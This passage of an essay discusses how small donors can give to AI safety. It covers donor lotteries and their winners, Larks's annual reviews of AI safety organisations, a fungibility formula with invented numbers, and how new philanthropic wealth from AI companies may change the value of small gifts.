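If the donor instead puts the $2,000 into a $100,000 lottery, they have a 2% chance of directing the whole pot. They do the research only if they win, and a 20% improvement is then worth $20,000. The expected gain is still $400 (2% of $20,000), but the expected research time is only 0.4 hours (2% of 20 hours), so each expected hour yields $1,000.

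If a donor puts *x* dollars into a pot of *B* dollars, and *h* hours of research improve a gift by a fraction *g*, the expected gain is (*x*/*B*) × *gB* = *gx*, which doesn't depend on the size of the pot. The expected research time is *hx*/*B*, which shrinks as the pot grows.

The winner also has reason to keep researching. If another 80 hours improved the choice by a further 10%, they would add $10,000 to the value of a $100,000 pot, but only $200 to a $2,000 gift. A winner can consider grants that a small donor can't, such as paying for a new organisation's first year. Experienced grantmakers are also more willing to spend an afternoon advising someone with $100,000 than someone with $2,000.

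Entrants don't need to agree on where the money should go. Someone who cares only about AI safety can enter alongside people who care about farm animals, because entering doesn't change their chances of winning. Entries rarely add up to exactly the size of the pot, so these lotteries have relied on a guarantor who makes up the difference and decides where the money goes if the draw falls on the part nobody bought.

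### What the winners did

Winners have used the money in very different ways. Timothy Telleen-Lawton won the first draw, in the winter of 2016–17. Ten years later, he was on the tentative list of funders for Lightcone's first round, with about $200,000.

Adam Gleave won a $100,000 lottery in 2017 and wrote a public report on his choices. He divided the money among a group working on how to feed people after a disaster, a project on wild animal suffering, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI. He later joined the committee of the Long-Term Future Fund and co-founded FAR AI. The anonymous winner of a $500,000 pot in 2018 had, by late 2020, recommended $366,400 in grants to four organisations working on COVID-19 and one working on farm animals. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, won another $500,000 pot in 2019 and used about $40,000 of it to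 employ an AI safety researcher for a year.

So an AI safety donor who lost to one of these people might have seen most of the pot go to other causes. That doesn't make the lottery a worse bet, but it may disappoint people who like to know what their money did. These winners are also a poor guide to how an ordinary entrant would choose, since two of them went on to start well-known AI safety organisations and few small donors have that expertise.

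### Objections to donor lotteries

Even after 100 hours of research, a lottery winner will usually know less than a professional grantmaker. Supporters of lotteries reply that winners can ask grantmakers for advice or give the whole pot to a fund. In theory, a donor who would otherwise have given to a fund therefore loses nothing by entering. But winners may feel that giving the money to a fund would waste their win, and choose something more original but worse. Entering anonymously relieves the pressure from other people, though not the winner's own wish to prove they can choose grants well.

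Lotteries are also a poor choice for donors who already know of something good that nobody else will fund. A donor who has met the researcher trying to get to Seoul, and thinks the trip worthwhile, should pay the $2,050, because a 2% chance of directing $100,000 is no help to someone who needs a plane ticket this month. The organisers agreed that such donors should give directly.

It is less clear whether lotteries are good for the field as a whole. The winner thinks more carefully, but everyone who loses has less reason to think about giving. The winner will also probably support only a handful of projects, whereas the separate donors might have supported dozens and told others what they found. The organisers answered that if lotteries became popular, there would be many winners supporting a wide range of projects, and that entrants should keep some money to give directly. Critics replied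 that entrants would put little thought into giving that money.

Lotteries never became popular enough to test the organisers' answer. The last regular draw, in January 2025, attracted only 21 donors, who paid in an average of about $5,170. At the usual odds for its $200,000 pot, the average entrant had a 2.6% chance of winning, and there was a 46% chance that no donor would win. Donors who want to organise another lottery will need to find a guarantor and a charity willing to hold the money.

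## When can a small donor choose better than a fund?

Each year from 2016 to 2021, a forum writer known as Larks reviewed AI safety organisations, what they had published and what it had cost, so that donors could decide for themselves where to give. This is the most sustained attempt anyone has made to help individual donors choose. At the time of the last review, Larks gave to a pooled fund, the Long-Term Future Fund.

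### How Larks compared organisations

Larks read the papers each organisation had published that year, summarised the more important ones and considered whether somebody else would have written them anyway. Larks then compared each organisation's output with its budget to get a rough idea of what the average dollar had bought.

Larks then estimated how badly the organisation needed money by dividing its cash and promised grants by its planned spending for the next year. At the end of 2021, AI Safety Support, which coached newcomers to the field, had about $440,000 and planned to spend $650,000, so its money would last roughly eight months. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had $6.6 million, enough for nearly two years at its planned spending of $3.6 million a year. Larks was sceptical of groups that sought donations to build reserves covering much more than 18 months of spending.

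Larks had no formula for turning all this into a ranking, and admitted in the second review to having once again "failed to reduce charity selection to a science". In the same review, Larks called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute a long shot, but more or less irreplaceable if its view of the problem was right. Larks also praised the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute for producing so much on a far smaller budget.

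The method suited established groups that published papers. Larks paid less attention to outreach, which is harder to measure, and new groups had no record to read. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began keeping most of its results private, and Larks couldn't tell whether it was doing valuable secret work or had found nothing. By 2021 Larks also had many conflicts of interest, some confidential, and told readers to assume one for every organisation.

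By then there were fewer opportunities for an independent donor to find. Many of the groups doing the best research were companies or already had enough money, and others disclosed too little to evaluate. Larks had asked organisations which group other than themselves they would most like to see funded, and the Long-Term Future Fund was the most common answer by a wide margin. Some may have named it because they hoped for grants from it, though Larks thought this explained little of the result. Larks chose the fund mainly because it supported individual researchers, and published the choice in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first.

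### Why Larks stopped

The reviews took a lot of time, and conflicts of interest had accumulated. Larks (2022), in *Larks's Quick takes*, also argued that small donors had few good options left. If Open Philanthropy or FTX already supported a large organisation, an outside gift would almost entirely replace their money, so a donor might as well pick any of them. If those funders had turned a large organisation down, a donor who liked it was probably wrong. If they hadn't heard of a small organisation, Larks probably couldn't help either.

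Sempere, who had checked the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees, replied that the reviews might now do more good by changing large funders' minds. Larks was writing in August 2022, about three months before FTX collapsed and one of the two funders in the argument disappeared.

A simple formula helps to test the rest of the argument. Suppose a share *f* of a gift displaces other money. The chosen organisation does *a* units of good per dollar, and the displaced money does *b* units wherever it goes instead. Each dollar given is then worth:

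(1 − *f*) × *a* + *f* × *b*

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a large funder supports two well-known groups and cuts its grant to each by 80 cents for every dollar that group gets from other donors.

| Gift to | Good per dollar at the chosen group (*a*) | Share displaced (*f*) | Good per displaced dollar (*b*) | Value of each dollar given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known group A | 10 | 0.8 | 6 | 6.8 |
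| Well-known group B | 8 | 0.8 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Little-known project | 8 | 0.1 | 6 | 7.8 |

Group A is much better than group B, but a donor who works this out gains only 0.4 per dollar instead of 2. That is why Larks thought one might as well support any of the big groups. The little-known project is the best choice, even though it is no better than group B, because hardly anyone else would have paid for it.

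Even a fully fungible gift is worth *b*, because it frees the large funder's money for other grants. A donor who trusts that funder therefore loses little to fungibility, but one who thinks it backs harmful work should use a low or even negative *b*.

A matching offer makes *f* negative if the funder would have withheld the match without the gift, because the gift then draws money in. With a match of 50 cents on the dollar, a gift to group A would be worth 1.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6, or 12. Larks considered most matching offers tied to a single charity somewhat dishonest, so it's worth asking whether the funder would really withhold the money.

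### Gifts that large funders can't easily make

One of the better replies to Larks is *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* (tlevin, 2024). tlevin worked on the AI governance and policy team at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, but was writing in a personal capacity and reported that several senior colleagues disagreed. tlevin listed four kinds of work where small donors may have an advantage: work that suffers if a major funder pays for most of it, work that needs money faster than a funder can assess it, political work with legal limits on each gift, and work in areas that the large funders have decided to avoid.

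The clearest case is political giving, where a billionaire who has reached the legal limit can't replace anyone else's gift. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Michael Dickens (2025) didn't expect Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, to struggle for money. But someone there told him that its best opportunities still depended on small donors, because the law caps gifts to its political action committee, the arm that spends money on elections.

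But US donors can't deduct political gifts from their taxes. Most of Dickens's charitable money was in a donor-advised fund, an account that gives the tax deduction up front and can't give to political groups. He was also considering two candidates for Congress who had sponsored state AI safety laws, but by late October he had too many unanswered questions to recommend anything political. In December 2024, just after an election, tlevin advised donors who wanted to back candidates not to rush, and that probably applies this December too.

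Independence is a weaker reason to choose a grantee yourself when the gift is small. tlevin suggested Epoch AI as a quick, fairly safe choice, and its founder said small gifts would pay for extra data and short reports. But Epoch had already received millions from Open Philanthropy, so *f* may well have been high. A gift of a few hundred dollars won't make Epoch independent, though gifts from several hundred donors might. Its founder also said it was "starved for feedback" and wanted short emails explaining why people gave. A large funder can't displace that feedback.

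### When the large funders have said no

Dickens planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and lobbies for a halt to the most advanced AI development. The group had no support from any grantmaker, and Larks would see that as a warning sign.

Dickens read it differently because, unlike most funders, he wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. A refusal is much weaker evidence about an organisation's quality if the funder and the donor disagree about what the organisation should be trying to achieve. In a separate review of 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities, Dickens estimated that advocacy, communication and other work to get safety ideas adopted received less than a tenth as much money as research.

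He had looked for a grantmaker to defer to but trusted none enough. He thinks a large minority of people in AI safety are predictably making things worse. The grantmaker he trusted most was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he used its list of groups that could use more money. But he wrote that he wasn't qualified to evaluate AI policy organisations and was doing it only because he trusted nobody else to.

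His research changed some of his views. In 2024 he had guessed that protests work, and when he later examined the evidence, he found it better than expected. But the good studies covered nationwide protests, and he found nothing comparable on small ones like PauseAI US's. The group's protests also had no big visible effect in the past year. He gave more weight to its letter-writing campaigns to Congress, which he believed nobody else was running. So the case for this gift depends partly on evidence and partly on a view of AI policy that a donor must already share.

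Someone without such a firm view will find refusals harder to interpret. Lydia Nottingham found this when she spent about 20 hours trying to estimate the cost-effectiveness of AI safety groups, much as the charity evaluator GiveWell does in global health (*'GiveWell for AI Safety'*, 2025). More than 50 organisations were too many to assess, so she narrowed the field to 13 nonprofits working on ways to make very advanced AI safe. Six of those were publicly asking for donations, and she couldn't rank them.

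She had expected long delays before results and serious risks of doing harm, which make estimates difficult. Donors also have little information. Often she had only a group's own appeal and the fact that it hadn't found money elsewhere. For example, she knew that Open Philanthropy had funded Timaeus, one of the 13, but not why, and she couldn't tell whether groups without such a grant had applied for one. She wanted large funders to publish more of their reasoning, and experts to be able to leave anonymous verdicts on Manifund, such as "Right idea, wrong team".

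A group may lack a grant only because a funder hasn't funded it yet. Manifund, for example, gave Timaeus a start-up grant several months before Open Philanthropy funded it.

### Backing people you know

Larks was right that a reviewer can't say much about a tiny organisation, but someone who has worked with its founder can. Larks recognised this in the reviews, writing that the newer an organisation is, the more of its money should come from people who know it closely.

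Zvi Mowshowitz's advice centres on adverse selection. Other funders have probably already backed the obviously excellent projects, so those left on public lists include many they considered and passed over. A donor can avoid this problem by knowing why a project lacks money. If the reason is that nobody else has heard of it, Mowshowitz calls funding it "a great trade".

His own list shows how quickly public recommendations go out of date. Of the 2024 applicants with whom he had no conflict of interest, he was most impressed by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI. By the time he published the 2025 list, it had all the money it needed for the time being. His top pick overall was Lightcone Infrastructure. He disclosed long friendships there and a seat on the board of its former parent organisation. He considered regranting funds a reasonable choice for small donors who don't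 want to do much research.

In *My 2025 donations (so far)*, Richard Ngo (2025) describes backing people he knew. He is far from a small donor. He had sold some of his OpenAI shares and directed about $460,000, including $100,000 of Manifund's money. He gave $100,000 to Lightcone because he respected Oliver Habryka's judgement. He gave another $100,000 to a researcher called Sahil, and $50,000 each to Janus, who explores the behaviour of AI models, and to a research group led by Jan Kulveit. He had productive research conversations with Sahil, Janus and Kulveit.

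Later in the year, he was still glad he had made those three grants. He would have changed some that he had made because he thought the AI safety community as a whole ought to fund them. He would have halved a $100,000 grant to Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, and skipped about $25,000 for a public debate. He concluded that he should rely on his own research taste, and then that his best option might be to hire research assistants. He reached these views only months after making the grants, so they aren't evidence of which grants worked.

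Small donors can pay for a friend's conference trip or a few weeks of work before a fund's committee would have opened the application. They can't hire a research team, and a gift to an individual usually brings no tax deduction. Ngo doesn't encourage people to donate until they have a few million dollars in assets, though one reader objected that this rules out nearly everybody.

tlevin chose to save instead, having seen enough good projects that large funders couldn't support, or couldn't support in time, to expect a chance at a really valuable five-figure gift within a few years. That makes sense for someone who sees such projects at work every week. Most small donors don't.

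### What independence costs

People who choose their own grantees have to listen to appeals for money. According to Mowshowitz, Jaan Tallinn created the Survival and Flourishing Fund largely so that he could truthfully tell people he didn't control the decisions. Otherwise he would always have had to wonder whether someone talking to him was really asking for money. Few people will court a donor with $500, but friends in the field may talk differently to an AI company employee who has $50,000 to give away.

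Groups that are good at getting noticed also have an advantage. Nottingham found three organisations only because they had posted on Manifund. Larks worried that backing impressive individuals leads donors to overfund skilled talkers and their own friends, and therefore gave more weight to past results. This is a problem for anyone relying on local knowledge, because donors find it hardest to turn down the people they know best.

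A more serious danger is that one of many donors acting separately will fund something harmful. Suppose 20 donors each consider a project that would do damage, and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly liking it. If their mistakes are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will fund it. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. A committee of five equally fallible donors, deciding by majority, would approve the project less than 1% of the time. But having many separate donors also makes it more likely that someone will fund a good project that most people underrate, so it matters whether sceptics think a project is useless or dangerous.

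Donors may disagree about which of these they are looking at. Dickens considers PauseAI US one of the few groups doing what is needed. In 2024 a critic argued that gifts to it did more harm than good, citing a protest against OpenAI's work with the Pentagon. The critic said the protest misrepresented a project on open-source cybersecurity tools. A $200 gift to a weak research project wastes only the $200, but a gift that helps an advocacy group damage the field's reputation also harms other people.

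Donors who publish their reasoning make their research more useful and their mistakes easier to catch. One reader told Dickens that his posts had inspired much of nearly $30,000 in donations over a year, 70% of it to AI policy groups. Donors who follow such posts will also repeat any mistakes in them.

### Will AI-company money make small gifts pointless?

All this may change if the people getting rich from AI give away as much as they have promised. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion and noted that Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged 80% of their wealth. According to The Next Web, she put the combined philanthropic assets at about $370 billion, counting Anthropic's employees. Spending 10% of that each year would release $37 billion. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall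 to Work* (2026) gives the top of her range as $100 billion.

Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which made the founders' pledge worth $112 billion. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

The estimate of yearly giving is much less certain than the estimate of the assets behind it. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, found 10% a year plausible but stressed that the amount depends on the share prices of two volatile companies. The political theorist Rob Reich pointed out that even wealthy people have historically given only 1 to 1.5% of their wealth a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield $4 to $6 billion a year. Reich also expects a lot of money to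 stay in donor-advised funds, though Berger believes those pay out around 20% a year on average.

The pledged money may not arrive. In June 2026, Noah Birnbaum asked for the best case that it won't in his running forum thread, *Noah Birnbaum's Quick takes*. Marcus Abramovitch replied that he knew of no legal mechanism binding Anthropic's founders and that few people who promise to give away fortunes do so. He had more faith in some of the employees, who have signed binding agreements to donate part of their stock.

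Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, but even one per cent of $37 billion would be more than ten times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025. Berger expects giving in this area to grow unusually fast.

This weakens the case for small gifts to established groups. More large funders will be ready to fill these groups' budgets, so *f* will rise, and the groups' best projects will already have money. Legal caps on political gifts will also do less to keep small gifts valuable, since thousands of newly rich employees can each give the maximum.

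The case for giving to early-stage projects this winter looks stronger. A researcher who gets $5,000 now can have results to show by the time the new donors are able to give, and the field will need more organisations that can use large sums well. If the new wealth arrives on schedule, the gift may only have brought the work forward by a few months, but if it doesn't, the project might never have started without the gift. tlevin's plan to save for a better opportunity looks less attractive than it did in 2024, because a donor who waits may be competing with far richer people to fund the same projects.

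Groups that criticise AI companies are the main exception. Some won't want money that comes from those companies' shares, and some of the new donors won't want to fund them, so small gifts from people with no stake in the industry could become more valuable to these groups.
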